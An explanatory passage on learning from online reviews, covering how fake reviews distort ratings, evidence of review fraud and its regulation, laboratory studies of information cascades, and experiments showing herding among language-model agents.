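Paying real customers for praise has the same effect as inventing it. If a discount persuades 30 percent of disappointed diners to leave a like, the probability of a like is again 0.86 for a good place and 0.58 for a bad one. A bad place could also fool readers who take the page at face value by deleting 58 percent of its dislikes, even though every remaining review would be honest.

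### Not knowing how many reviews are fake

Readers rarely know f, and they cannot infer it from the share of likes alone. A bad restaurant where two thirds of the reviews are fake has 80 percent likes, the same share as an honest good one. Suppose that half of all restaurants are good and never cheat, and that one in ten bad ones cheats this much while the rest are honest. If a page has 80 percent likes, the odds that the restaurant is good then cannot rise above 10 to 1, however many reviews there are.

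A rough limit on the share of fake reviews is enough to restore learning. If fakes never make up more than half of a page's reviews, a bad place shows at most 70 percent likes and a good one at least 80 percent. The two ranges don't overlap, so Acemoglu and colleagues' strict separation condition holds. Learning is slow, however, because a reader may need about 180 reviews to tell 80 percent from 70 percent.

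It also matters which places cheat. If only bad places fake 30 percent of their reviews, a reader who knows this needs about 42 reviews to recognise a good place. If only good places do, she needs about 10, fewer than if nobody cheated, because the fake reviews become a sign of quality.

Theorists have reached opposite conclusions about whether sellers of worse or better products are more likely to spend more on fake reviews. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, describe two models from 2006. In Mayzlin's model, producers of worse products spend more, which harms buyers. Dellarocas's model has an equilibrium in which the seller of the better product spends more, which benefits buyers.

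Fake reviews can do more damage early on, when they may determine whether any honest reviews follow. In an earlier example, dislikes from the first three guests were enough to end a hotel's bookings. A rival could post those three dislikes himself, and if readers believed them, no one would book a room and leave an honest review. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) uses a simulation to study a related problem. Displayed averages steer people towards some of fifty items, which they then rate honestly. A single malicious reviewer can therefore influence which items get honest reviews at all.

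### Evidence that sellers cheat

Researchers can't directly observe which reviews are fake, so they look for patterns that cheating would produce. Mayzlin and colleagues compared reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized and large American cities on two travel sites, Tripadvisor and Expedia. In 2011 anyone could post a review on Tripadvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months.

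The researchers tested whether the gap between Tripadvisor and Expedia ratings was different for hotels with more reason to cheat. The average gap would not measure fraud, because the sites have different users. The average hotel had 3.52 stars on Tripadvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, which might only mean that Tripadvisor's users were harsher. Independent hotels with small owners have the least to lose from cheating, because a fake review helps only one hotel, but exposure can hurt every hotel under the same owner. When Tripadvisor caught an executive of one Irish hotel soliciting good reviews, for example, it also removed reviews from other hotels in the group.

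They estimate that such a hotel has about seven more fake positive reviews on Tripadvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that a hotel next door to one has about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 reviews, so seven fakes would be about 6 percent of the total, well below the 36 percent in the example. Thirty of the 120 reviews had one or two stars, so six fake negative reviews would be a fifth of the low ratings.

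These figures are differences between types of hotel, so they would not include any cheating that all hotels do equally. They also depend on the assumption that users of the two sites value a hotel's ownership and neighbours in the same way.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, about 16 percent of which Yelp's filter had flagged as suspicious. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones had more positive reviews flagged, chains had fewer, and restaurants facing more competition had more negative ones flagged. These patterns suggest that businesses with the most to gain are the most likely to fake reviews. Yelp had also run a sting to catch businesses trying to buy reviews, and those it caught fit the same explanation, so the patterns probably don't just reflect what Yelp's software looks for.

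In a third study, *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio observed the buying of reviews directly. They collected data by hand from Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers for Amazon products, then tracked those products' ratings and sales. Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in ratings, and a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy allowed them to show that the manipulation had a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for young products. This favours Mayzlin's account over Dellarocas's, at least on Amazon, since a good product should not disappoint the buyers that fake reviews attract.

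### What buyers lose

Akesson and colleagues (2023) measured the harm in an online experiment, *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, with 10,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant chose one of five equally priced products on an imitation of Amazon. One product was inferior, one was superior and three were average. Some participants saw fake positive reviews of the inferior product, and they were more likely to choose it. The estimated loss was about 12 cents per dollar spent. A short lesson about fake reviews reduced the loss by 44 percent.

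The number of fakes in this experiment was fixed, but real sellers can respond when buyers grow warier. Knapp, in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, models a market where some readers know about fakes and others do not. In the model, fakes blend in with real reviews and persuade people, and making more readers aware of fakes affects the two groups in opposite directions. Teaching people about fakes may therefore help those who are taught without helping everyone.

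On a real site, buyers may lose by trusting fake reviews and also by doubting honest ones. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) estimates both losses with a model of demand on Amazon, in which shoppers judge quality by the reviews and how much they trust them. Most of the harm comes from misinformation, which leads people to buy worse products. Mistrust also causes mistakes, but when ratings count for less, sellers have to compete harder on price, and the lower prices offset most of that loss. Honest sellers lose sales to dishonest ones.

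Platforms have mixed incentives to act against fake reviews. In the same model, according to UCLA Anderson Review, quietly removing fakes costs the platform the most revenue in the short run, because it loses the inflated sales without gaining trust. The most profitable policy would be to convince the public that policing is strict while blocking only enough fakes to make this believable.

### What a platform's own figures can tell

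Review sites publish reports on the fraud they catch. Trustpilot released its latest in November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026), the accompanying research argues that reviews now matter beyond review sites because shoppers use AI to research purchases.

The number of reviews a site removes is a poor guide to how many fakes remain. Suppose 30 of every 100 submitted reviews are fake positive reviews, and a filter catches 80 percent of them while wrongly removing 5 percent of the genuine ones. It removes 27.5 reviews, and about 8 percent of those left are fake. A filter that catches only 30 percent of the fakes, with the same error rate on genuine reviews, removes just 12.5 reviews, but 24 percent of those left are fake.

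Estimates of the overall share of fake reviews are no more certain. *Fake and misleading reviews* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), cites research suggesting that up to half of online reviews are fake. In the restaurant example, a reader who applied that figure to a page of honest reviews would gradually conclude that a good restaurant was bad.

### Reviews written by language models

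Language models make fake reviews cheaper to produce and remove some of the clues that exposed them. Mayzlin and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Ott and co-authors hired people online to write fake hotel reviews and trained software to tell them from real ones. The real reviews were more specific about the layout of rooms and buildings. But the hired writers had never seen the hotels, so this difference may not expose fakes written by hotel staff, who know the rooms.

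A language model can generate a detailed review that isn't based on any experience of the product. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant. The FTC alleged that the tool added specific details unrelated to the user's input, and that some subscribers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews.

Fake-review businesses combine such tools with human writers. In September 2026, Singapore's competition regulator alleged that one provider had supplied about 100 businesses with AI-generated reviews, reviewers paid through Telegram, and a dashboard for managing their ratings (AsiaOne, *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers*, 2026). *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes similar open markets on Facebook, where sellers offer free products or commissions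 for five-star reviews.

Fake reviews were hard to detect from their text even before language models. The economist Brett Hollenbeck told Nautilus that the writers are paid to get past Amazon's filter, so they write whatever seems authentic. Any published clue stops working once writers learn to avoid it. This applies to the CMA's advice to shoppers, which includes being wary of reviews that seem too polished and paying attention to three- and four-star reviews, since these are unlikely to be fake. The advice about stars is sound as long as sellers buy only top ratings, because reviews that nobody fakes keep their likelihood ratio, like the dislikes in the restaurant example. If most shoppers followed it, sellers would start to buy four-star reviews.

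### The law

In the United States, an FTC (2024) regulation that took effect in October 2024 bans making, selling or buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and allows fines for knowing violations. A business that buys fake reviews is liable if it knew or should have known that they were false. The regulation also bans fake followers and views, and payment for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. It does not ban payment that is independent of the verdict, which fits the arithmetic above, since only payment tied to a verdict turns dislikes into likes.

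The maximum fine is $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). If each review counted as a separate violation, the seven extra fakes that Mayzlin and colleagues attribute to a small independent hotel could bring fines of more than $370,000. By comparison, Fortune's *Yelp's fake review problem* (2013) reports that New York's attorney general fined 19 companies a total of $350,000 after a year-long sting in which officials posed as owners of a Brooklyn yogurt shop.

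Enforcement has been light. According to DLA Piper (2025), by December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in one case, which involved testimonials from people who had not disclosed that they worked for the company. That month it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. It also set aside its order against Rytr, which had barred the company from offering AI-written reviews. The FTC now argues that the possibility of misuse does not make a tool unlawful and that the order burdened AI innovation. The rule still applies to people who post or buy reviews written by such a tool.

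The United Kingdom puts more responsibility on the sites. Since April 2025 the law has banned fake reviews and any paid review that does not clearly disclose the payment, even if the payment did not depend on the reviewer's opinion. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. RPC's *CMA launches 5 x investigations into fake and misleading review practices* (2026) notes that the regulator's guidance covers overall ratings, summaries, review counts and rankings as well as the reviews themselves.

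The CMA can fine companies up to 10 percent of global turnover without going to court. In March 2026 it opened five investigations. One concerns whether Autotrader left out one-star reviews that the review company Feefo had moderated, another whether Just Eat's system inflated star ratings, and a third whether Pasta Evangelists offered undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews. The CMA has not concluded that any of the companies broke the law, and Cochrane (2026) wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* in October that the investigations were continuing. After an earlier sweep of more than 100 review publishers, the CMA sent advisory letters to 54 firms, and 90 percent of them made changes.

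In the European Union, a 2019 directive that has applied since May 2022 bans submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews. Traders that display reviews must say whether and how they check that reviewers bought or used the product, and may not claim that reviewers did so without taking reasonable steps to check. Readers can use this disclosure to judge roughly how easy it would be to post a fake review, but they can't tell from it how many fakes got through.

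## How people and AI agents use others' decisions in experiments

Even when a page has no fake reviews, readers learn the truth only if they draw the right conclusions from it, as the Bayesian models assume they do. This assumption is hard to test with booking data because researchers don't know what impression each traveller started with. In a laboratory, the experimenter gives participants their private signals, so she can work out what a Bayesian would have done and compare it with what they did.

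### Guessing the urn

Anderson and Holt ran the first laboratory test of cascades in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose one of two urns at random without showing the students which. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse. Each student in turn privately saw one ball from the chosen urn, then publicly guessed which urn it came from. Correct guesses earned money. This is the two-signal hotel model with signals that are correct two thirds of the time. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses leaned far enough one way to start one.

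That result fits Bayes' rule, but it also fits simpler rules. With these urns, for instance, a student who just counts guesses and her own ball gives the same answer as a Bayesian. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested whether cascades come from Bayesian updating and found little support for it. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

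*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 social learning experiments and estimated how often each choice was correct, given how people actually played. When the better choice was to follow others against one's own signal, most decisions were wrong. The average player contradicted her own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, whereas a player with correct expectations would do so whenever the odds were above 1 to 1.

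In Anderson and Holt's design, when a student hears two guesses for one urn and then draws a ball that favours the other, the odds are 2 × 2 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, in favour of the urn the others guessed. The real odds are a little lower because earlier students sometimes guess badly. Weizsäcker's average player would therefore still hesitate at the decision that starts a cascade in theory.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, argue that Weizsäcker's method exaggerates the bias. He estimated the accuracy of the signals from the draws that occurred, but the players knew the true accuracy. The comment applies his method to hypothetical players who have correct beliefs but choose with some random error. Such players are equally likely to choose either option when each has a 0.5 probability of being correct. The method put that point at 0.56 or 0.66, depending on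 the amount of error, so it showed a bias in players who had none.

They then redid the analysis with the true accuracies, on a nearly identical collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, and still found a bias, though a smaller one than Weizsäcker had. Players were as likely as not to abandon their own signal when the probability that it was wrong reached 0.61 (odds of about 1.6 to 1), down from 0.68 in the earlier analysis. They made the better choice in 92 percent of the cases where they should have trusted themselves and in 60 percent of the cases where they should have followed others (Weizsäcker had found 44 percent). When they should have followed others, they earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have paid, but a coin toss would earn 77 percent wherever the best choice is right 65 percent of the time.

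A person who follows her own signal for too long makes worse choices herself but gives more information to everyone who chooses after her. In the earlier hotel example, with two bookings on record and signals that are 70 percent accurate, in theory every later visitor books and nobody learns anything more. If visitors with a bad signal instead book only 60 percent of the time, each further booking has a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.72, or about 1.2, and ten bookings multiply the odds that the hotel is good by about 7. If the hotel is poor, 28 percent of visitors now go to the chain, so a run of wrong bookings soon breaks. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the longer sequences they ran for *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007). Cascades formed, broke and formed again, more often on the right answer than before.

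### Why people discount what others know

People may combine evidence badly, or they may combine it well but start with too low an opinion of others. Most newer evidence supports the second explanation.

In an experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker, players could buy a private signal for a small fee. In equilibrium only the first player buys one and the rest copy her, but many others bought signals too, even when it was not profitable. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for attention instead of money, with participants working hard to find the answer themselves when they could have learned it from others. But when they only had to combine other people's guesses, their average beliefs were close to what Bayes' rule implies, given how accurate they thought those people were.

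*Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2021) examined the same question with a finer measure. Each participant in turn saw a private signal and everyone's earlier statements, then stated a belief about the value of a good instead of choosing between two options. This let the researchers compare two errors. One is the naive double counting described in the earlier section, which gives the first people in the line far too much influence. The other is overconfidence, in which each person thinks that her own signal is better than other people's, or that she reads it better.

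One error makes beliefs too weak and the other makes them too strong. Suppose five people in a row receive favourable signals with an accuracy of 0.7. The odds that the good is valuable should be 69 to 1. If the fifth person gives each earlier signal half its proper weight, she puts the odds at about 13 to 1. If everyone counts naively, she puts them at about 770,000 to 1, because the earlier signals are counted repeatedly. The overconfident person still learns in the right direction, though too slowly, whereas a naive crowd can become certain of something false.

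The experiment supported the overconfidence explanation. According to *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026), people gave their own signal about the right weight but underweighted their predecessors' information by a roughly constant amount. Early movers had no special influence. In the number-adding game of Eyster and colleagues, by contrast, people who made errors mostly leaned towards double counting. The entries in that game were plain sums, so players had less reason to doubt that others had read their own signals properly.

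In *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment* (2022), De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues asked for the second person's belief twice, before and after she saw her own signal. If the signal agreed with what she had inferred from the first person, she weighted it correctly. If it disagreed, she gave it too much weight. They suggest that she begins with several possible views of how far to trust her predecessor and settles on one after seeing her own signal. A contrary signal favours the view that he was wrong. If the same holds on a review site, a traveller whose own impression of a hotel is poor would use it as a reason to discount the people who liked the hotel.

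Doubts about other people's judgement cannot fully explain why people underuse others' information, however. Conlon et al. (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, gave pairs of people separate draws of balls and asked for guesses based on all the draws. Even when the experimenter told participants what their partner had drawn, their guesses responded 87 percent less to the partner's draws than to their own. The gap was 46 percent when the partners could also talk. In a second experiment, with 292 adults, it was 41 percent even when participants sat beside their partner and could watch. The draws required no interpretation, so participants had no judgement to distrust. People seem to treat evidence as weaker simply because somebody else received it.

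### When copying makes people more accurate

Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, tested a case where other people's choices should in theory be worthless. They divided 606 students into groups and had them guess the majority colour of an urn with six balls of one colour and four of the other. In each of a game's 20 rounds, every student guessed and then saw one new ball, which was the majority colour with probability 0.6. One randomly chosen round paid $20 for a correct guess and $5 for a wrong one.

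The groups differed in what they could see. Bayesian players would have done as follows:

| What each person sees | Group size | Correct in round 3 | Correct in round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own signals only | any | 60% | 81% |
| Own signals and others' choices | 4 | 68% | 86% |
| Own signals and others' choices | 8 | 73% | 90% |
| Everyone's signals | 4 | 71% | 96% |
| Everyone's signals | 8 | 79% | over 99% |

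A Bayesian who can see everyone's signals gains nothing from also seeing their choices, because the choices contain no further evidence. Students, however, did about five percentage points better on average when they could also see the choices. When the tally of colours was fairly close, they picked the better-supported colour 79 percent of the time if they could see one another's choices and 73 percent if they could not.

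The students needed the help because they were poor at adding up signals. After the first round, each student in a group of eight had information from eight balls, and about 84 percent picked the majority colour (either colour counted in a tie). Someone who looked only at her own ball would have done so 77 percent of the time. The tallies became harder to read in later rounds. By the last round a group had seen 152 balls. If 83 were red and 69 green, the researchers would still class this as weak evidence, but the odds in favour of red are 1.5¹⁴, or about 290 to 1. The students apparently responded to the proportion, which is only 55 percent red, when they should have used the difference of 14.

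Agranov and colleagues describe this with a simple rule. A person chooses red with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(βS + γA)))

where S measures how far the signals favour red. A is +1 if a randomly picked member of the group chose red last time, −1 if that member chose green, and 0 if the person cannot see others' choices. (The signal measure S is the difference between the colours divided by a power of the number of balls, so the same lead counts for less in a longer record.) With the illustrative values β = 1/2 and γ = 1, and the difference divided by the square root of the number of balls, a person who sees 83 red and 69 green balls but nobody's choices picks red 64 percent of the time. If she also sees that six of the seven others have just chosen red, that rises to 77 percent. She is copying people who saw exactly what she saw, but their slips are not the same as hers, so their choices correct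 some of her mistakes.

Students who conformed to fit in would have followed the group whatever the signals, but these students hardly reacted to the others when the signals were strong. Students who scored higher on an intelligence test relied somewhat more on others' choices. In both the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of the sample, students who relied more on others' choices when evidence was weak guessed correctly more often, 91 against 81 percent among the higher scorers and 86 against 70 percent among the lower ones. These differences in accuracy are correlations, since nobody assigned students to copy. Another weakness of the design is that students who saw only signals played online, while half of those who also saw choices played in a laboratory. The researchers compared the online and laboratory sessions of that second group and found no real difference.

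In other groups the students saw one another's choices but not their signals, as on a booking site. They learned faster than students working alone, and were right more often in round 13 than the solo students were in round 20. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four, although twice as many people were supplying information. When students could see signals as well as choices, groups of eight did better than groups of four by about ten points.

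A group may have to reach a certain size before copying helps. In an experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini with groups of two, the quality of guesses did not differ significantly, whatever the players could see of each other's choices.

### Dishes, songs and a planted vote

Players in laboratory experiments earn money for being right, not for matching the crowd. Outside the laboratory, a popular choice can attract people for reasons unrelated to learning. Bikhchandani and colleagues list several, including a preference for conformity, concern for one's reputation and the direct benefits of choosing what others choose. Popularity also makes an option easier to notice.

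The restaurant experiment by Cai and colleagues tested whether the ranking affected orders only by drawing attention to certain dishes. Placards that drew attention to dishes without ranking them had no significant effect. Diners who saw the ranking also gave some sign of enjoying the meal more. This is evidence of learning rather than conformity, because a diner who ordered a dish just to go along with strangers would have no particular reason to like it. It is weaker evidence than the orders, though, since people may say they enjoyed a dish because they know it is popular.

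*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), better known as the Music Lab, examined how such influence builds up as each visitor's choices affect those of later visitors. About 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned visitors to separate "worlds". In one, visitors could not see what others had done. In the other eight, they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. When visitors saw these counts, popular songs became more popular, and different songs succeeded in each world. The effect was larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid.

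The two experiments differ partly because of attention. People look at the top of a list first, and few will try all 48 songs, so the effect of the ordered list reflects both what visitors learned from the counts and which songs they saw first. Music also has no correct answer, unlike the urn experiments, and a visitor who downloads a popular song may have learned that she is likely to enjoy it or may want to know what others are listening to.

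The early leaders lost some of their advantage. Van de Rijt (2022) reanalyzed the data, comparing each song's popularity with its appeal in the world without counts. According to figures in Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), the correlation rose from 0.63 in the first half of the downloads to 0.77 in the second when the songs were on a grid, and from 0.58 to 0.66 when they were in order. It rose in 15 of the 16 worlds, probably because visitors could hear a song before downloading it. Like hotel guests reviewing their own stay, they had evidence that did not depend on the crowd.

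In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied about 101,000 comments on a social news site, randomly giving some a single up-vote or down-vote as soon as they appeared. A planted up-vote made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25 percent on average. A planted down-vote had no lasting effect, because other users voted the comment back up.

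Readers did not know that the votes were random, so a Bayesian would have given some weight to both positive and negative votes. Where praise is common, as it is on most rating sites, a complaint is stronger evidence than praise, as in the restaurant example. The voters instead gave more weight to praise. Something besides learning must have influenced them, perhaps a pleasure in agreeing with praise and a wish to correct an unfair score. The planted votes also show that a rating can depend on earlier ratings even when the rater has read the comment.

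### Language-model agents

Software agents built on large language models now read one another's output, and *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the Bayesian theory to them. The paper treats each agent as a visitor in the hotel model. The language model turns a text, such as a product review, into a private signal. The social learning filter then applies, so the theory predicts that agents will soon ignore the texts they have just read. Agents herded in this way in the paper's experiments on judging product quality and recognising hate speech.

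They also found that a single agent's choices are consistent with those of a Bayesian who weighs the benefit of attention against the effort it takes. The test doesn't show how the model arrives at those choices. To delay herding, they propose a controller that decides when agents should consider the interests of later agents as well as their own best guess. This may be easier to arrange with AI agents than with travellers, since one designer can write the rules for all the agents.

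*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) makes no assumption about how agents reason. Each agent in its simulated social network sees how many of its contacts have shared a post, then chooses whether to share it too. The researchers measured how a single agent responds to each such situation and put those responses into a standard theory of how things spread on networks. This predicted whether a post would spread through a full simulation and what share of agents had to start sharing before it took off. The prediction failed when the measured responses did not account for how many accounts the agent followed.

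In the largest comparison with people, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab with 13 models. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-Next 80B and three sizes of Gemma 3. Each agent received a made-up personality with favourite genres, picked four of 48 newly written songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model had one world without counts, eight with counts and the songs in random order, and eight with the most recommended songs at the top. The experiment used 168,480 agents.

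All 13 populations drifted from what the same model recommended when it saw no counts. The average drift, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was about nine times the human figure when the songs were in random order and four times when they were ranked. In the ranked lists, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the smallest Gemma model drifted more than eight times as far. In most cases, parallel worlds also diverged from one another more than they did in the human data, but Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people when the lists were ranked.

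List position explains little of the agents' herding. In the worlds without counts, most of the models picked titles almost evenly from all parts of the list, whereas people strongly favoured some positions. The agents responded to the counts themselves, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in its written reasoning in every log. Since part of the human herding came from list position, the gap between people and models in their response to popularity alone may be wider than it appears in these figures.

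The agents also corrected themselves less reliably than people had. Songs' popularity came to match their independent appeal more closely in some ranked worlds and less closely in others, with an average change near zero. In all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal did. Agents that read the lyrics got new evidence, as visitors did by listening to the songs, but they could read only the lyrics of songs they had first picked by title while seeing the counts. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent examine twelve songs instead of four, herding weakened but did not disappear.

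The comparison with humans is rough because the people heard music by real bands, chose how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they wanted, while the agents did none of this. Each population consisted of copies of one model, so a hundred recommendations were probably far from independent. The agents also received no reward for good recommendations. Among the 13 models, those with higher scores on a general index of ability drifted less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 in the ranked worlds. Hashemi and colleagues expect the stronger models released since then to herd less on a task this simple. They are less sure about harder tasks, where agents can argue with one another or have something to gain by agreeing.

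## How well hotel and restaurant platforms fit the models

Real sites depart to some degree from all five assumptions behind the theory of learning from reviews. Restaurants change chefs, most customers never write a review, and many readers on Yelp or Booking.com look only at the average. In the experiments, by contrast, researchers decided what each participant could see.

| Assumption | What happens on real sites | What becomes harder for readers |
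|---|---|---|
| Quality is fixed | Chefs, managers and owners change, whatever the site | Becoming certain, because old reviews go out of date |
| Tastes don't depend on when a customer arrives | Enthusiasts may come first | Working out from the reputation who bought |
| Everyone rates honestly, by a known standard | The standard can shift with the price, with earlier ratings and, on Airbnb, with the prospect of a review from the host | Knowing the likelihood ratio of a review |
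| Everyone reviews, or silence is unrelated to quality | Few people review, and unhappy customers may be the least willing | Telling good places from poor ones by their share of praise |
| Readers know how reviews come about | Many rely on a rounded average | Correcting for everything above |

Most of the evidence comes from restaurants on Yelp and sellers on eBay, so applying it to hotels takes some judgement. Yelp, Google and Tripadvisor accept reviews without proof of a purchase, while Booking.com and Airbnb take them only from people who booked through the site. Requiring a booking makes fake reviews more expensive, but a hotel can still change after it is reviewed, and disappointed guests can still stay silent.

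### Do ratings move demand?

Ratings matter only if customers respond to them, which is hard to show because a good restaurant would be busy even without Yelp. Economists have tested for a response with a method called regression discontinuity, which here relies on Yelp rounding its averages to the nearest half star. A restaurant with an average of 3.74 appears with 3.5 stars, and one with 3.76 appears with 4. The two are almost equally good, so if the second is clearly busier, the displayed stars are the likely reason.

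Luca (2011), in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, analyzed revenue records from Washington State and found that one more star raises a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 percent. Ratings affected independent restaurants but not chains. Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, studied reservations. According to Yang (2012), in *Economists find Yelp significant to restaurants*, they used 148,000 reviews of 328 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area. Moving from 3 to 3.5 stars raised the chance that a restaurant was full at peak times from 13 to 34 percent, and moving from 3.5 to 4 added another 19 percentage points. Restaurants listed in well-known guidebooks or newspaper rankings saw no significant effect.

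Bayesian customers would behave in much the same way. Evidence that doubles the odds moves a belief of 0.5 to 0.67, but a belief of 0.95 only to 0.97. People already know what to expect from a chain or a famous restaurant, so they learn little from a star rating.

The jump at the rounding point also implies that many customers don't use the full history. Anyone who read the reviews would see almost no difference between averages of 3.74 and 3.76. Someone who sees only the stars can reasonably treat the two differently, because 3.5 stars covers averages from 3.25 to 3.75 and 4 stars covers averages from 3.75 to 4.25. These customers learn from a summary, so the results for summaries apply to them, rather than the faster rates for the full history. Luca found that they do use some other information on the page. They respond more to a rating based on many reviews, or on reviews by members with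 an "elite" badge, which Yelp gives to prolific reviewers whose work it rates highly, but the size of a reviewer's network of friends makes no difference.

Some of the extra business comes from people finding out that a place exists, not from learning about its quality. Localogy's *Study* (2023) reports research on Texas bars and restaurants in which simply having a Yelp page raised revenue by 5 to 10 percent. *The Effects of Online Review Platforms on Restaurant Revenue* (Fang, 2022), which also uses Texas data, gives better evidence of learning. Doubling review activity raised a good independent restaurant's revenue by 5 to 19 percent and lowered a poor one's by a similar amount, whereas extra publicity alone would have helped both.

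Ratings also affect which restaurants survive. *Social Learning and Local Consumption Amenities* (Anenberg, Kuang and Kung, 2018) followed 31,397 restaurants, bars and coffee shops in eight American metropolitan areas, of which 0.5 percent closed in a typical month. One more star lowered the monthly closure rate by 0.04 percentage points for a place with an average number of reviews, and by about 0.12 points for a place with 130 more reviews than average. This is consistent with Bayesian learning, since customers should trust an average more when it rests on more reviews. A later version (Anenberg and colleagues, 2022) used the rounding method and again found that low ratings make closure more likely. In its simulations, the closures that Yelp causes raise average restaurant quality by about 0.1 stars in the long run.

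For the closed restaurants, however, learning stops, as it does in Acemoglu and colleagues' model once nobody is willing to buy. A good restaurant with unlucky early reviews can therefore close before later reviews correct its reputation. The survivors' higher average quality doesn't show how often this happens.

### Who writes reviews

In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012) quote a journalist's 2011 estimate that 1 percent of Yelp users create content, 9 percent comment, rate or share, and 90 percent only read. Their own data cover 134,730 reviews of 4,101 Seattle restaurants, written between October 2004 and February 2010. Fewer than a tenth of the reviewers had elite status, but they wrote about a third of the reviews.

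Having few reviews, by itself, only slows learning. Dai and colleagues estimate that a typical Yelp rating differs from a restaurant's quality by a little under one star. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.95, it takes about 33 reviews to tell a 4-star restaurant from a 3.5-star one at odds of 99 to 1. Restaurants in Seattle had 33 reviews on average, but the median was 14, which would typically give odds of only 7 to 1.

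The greater danger is that people's experience determines whether they write a review. Hu, Zhang and Pavlou found that Amazon ratings cluster at one and five stars, which they attributed to people reviewing mainly when they have an extreme opinion. If content customers stay silent, a product averaging 3.5 stars may have hardly any 3-star or 4-star reviews, so the average matches almost no reviewer's experience. Bayesian readers can still learn from such ratings, since Acemoglu and colleagues' model allows for customers with middling experiences who leave no review, but they need to know how wide that middle range is.

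Dai and colleagues looked for the same two-peaked pattern on Yelp and did not find it. They also cite a comparison by Wang, who found that the same restaurants were less likely to get extreme ratings on Yelp than on Citysearch and Yahoo Local, where reviewers were anonymous. Whether customers with moderate opinions post reviews may therefore depend on the site as much as on the customers. Yelp's reviewers have profiles and followers and can earn a badge, which gives them a reason to write about an ordinary dinner.

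Early customers may also differ from later ones. Li and Hitt found that Amazon book ratings tend to fall over time, and attributed this to enthusiasts buying and reviewing first. In the earlier models, a reader with the full history could work out from the reputation alone how keen each reviewer must have been. If enthusiasts come first whatever the reputation, the reader also has to know how quickly ordinary customers replace them.

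Ratings fall over time in Seattle too. Dai and colleagues estimate that a restaurant's second review, which came about five months after its first on average, was 0.13 to 0.14 stars higher than a review of the same restaurant would have been a year later. They also estimate that a review after six years would be 0.38 to 0.48 stars lower than one after eighteen months, though this extrapolates slightly because their data cover little more than five years.

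A fall like this can mean that later diners are harder to please or that restaurants get worse. An old restaurant with a 3.7-star average is probably better than that if later diners are stricter, but probably worse if restaurants decline, because the average includes its best years. Dai and colleagues checked whether later reviewers were a poorer match for a restaurant, judging by the cuisines and prices they usually reviewed, and found no significant difference. But they could not settle the question from ratings alone, so they did their calculations under both assumptions.

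### Do earlier ratings sway later ones?

Reviewers can usually see a restaurant's rating before they add their own. Dai and colleagues describe what a reviewer does with the formula

rating = (1 − ρ) × (own experience + leniency) + ρ × best estimate of quality

The best estimate uses Bayes' rule to combine all the earlier reviews with the reviewer's own experience. If ρ is 0, she ignores the earlier reviews when she rates. If ρ is positive, she moves her rating towards them, and if it is negative, she exaggerates her disagreement with them.

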